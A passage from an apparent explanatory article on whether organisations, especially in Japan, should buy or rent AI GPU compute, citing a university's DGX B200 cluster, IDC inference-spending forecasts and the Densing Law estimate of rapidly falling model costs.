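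Some organisations have good reasons to buy. Tokyo University of Technology has a machine with 12 Nvidia DGX B200 servers, according to the reseller G-DEP Advance (ジーデップ・アドバンス). The servers hold 96 GPUs, which would cost about ¥1.1 billion a year to rent from Highreso around the clock. A university can share them among many research groups and students, so it can keep them busy more easily than a firm with one project can. IDC (2026), a market-research company, also expects companies to build dedicated systems around their own data and workloads. For a hospital or a bank, control over its data may justify buying a machine even if the break-even calculation favours renting.

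IDC forecasts that Japanese spending on AI servers for inference will overtake spending on training in 2027 and reach about 60% of the total by 2030. It expects companies to compete less on how many GPUs they have and more on how well they deliver inference. The shift to inference could help companies that own GPUs if AI agents run overnight, when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. But if most of the demand comes during office hours, a shared cloud can use its GPUs better than any single firm can.

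### The falling cost of AI

The rapid fall in the cost of running AI is the strongest argument against buying, and against the idea that compute decides who can take part. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, then divides that by the given model's actual parameter count. For open models, this ratio doubled about every three months, or about 16-fold growth a year.

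At that rate, a model with about 4.4 billion parameters can match one with 70 billion from a year earlier, and takes a sixteenth of the arithmetic to run. But the estimate depends on benchmarks, and developers may have tuned their newer models to do well on them.

A firm that pays by the task gets these savings automatically. If its workload stays the same and prices fall steadily to a sixteenth over the first year, its bill for that year is about 34% of what it would have been at the opening price. A firm that buys enough GPUs for today's workload may find most of them idle a year later, unless it has found more work for them. Waiting can also make sense, but only if a year without the system costs the firm less than it saves by waiting.

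Still, a 16-fold fall in the cost of a result wouldn't mean that GPU rents had fallen 16-fold. Much of the saving comes from better models and software, which the owner of an old machine can also download. Shimizu's A100s can run far better models today than they could when Nvidia launched the chip in 2020. So the falling cost is more a reason to buy a smaller machine, or to buy later, than a reason never to buy one.

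Someone also has to pay for the progress. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is good for its size partly because Meta paid for a very long training run, and developers often train small models on text generated by much larger ones. Leading laboratories still spend heavily on compute because their rivals benefit from the same efficiency gains, and a laboratory that used those gains only to cut costs would soon fall behind.
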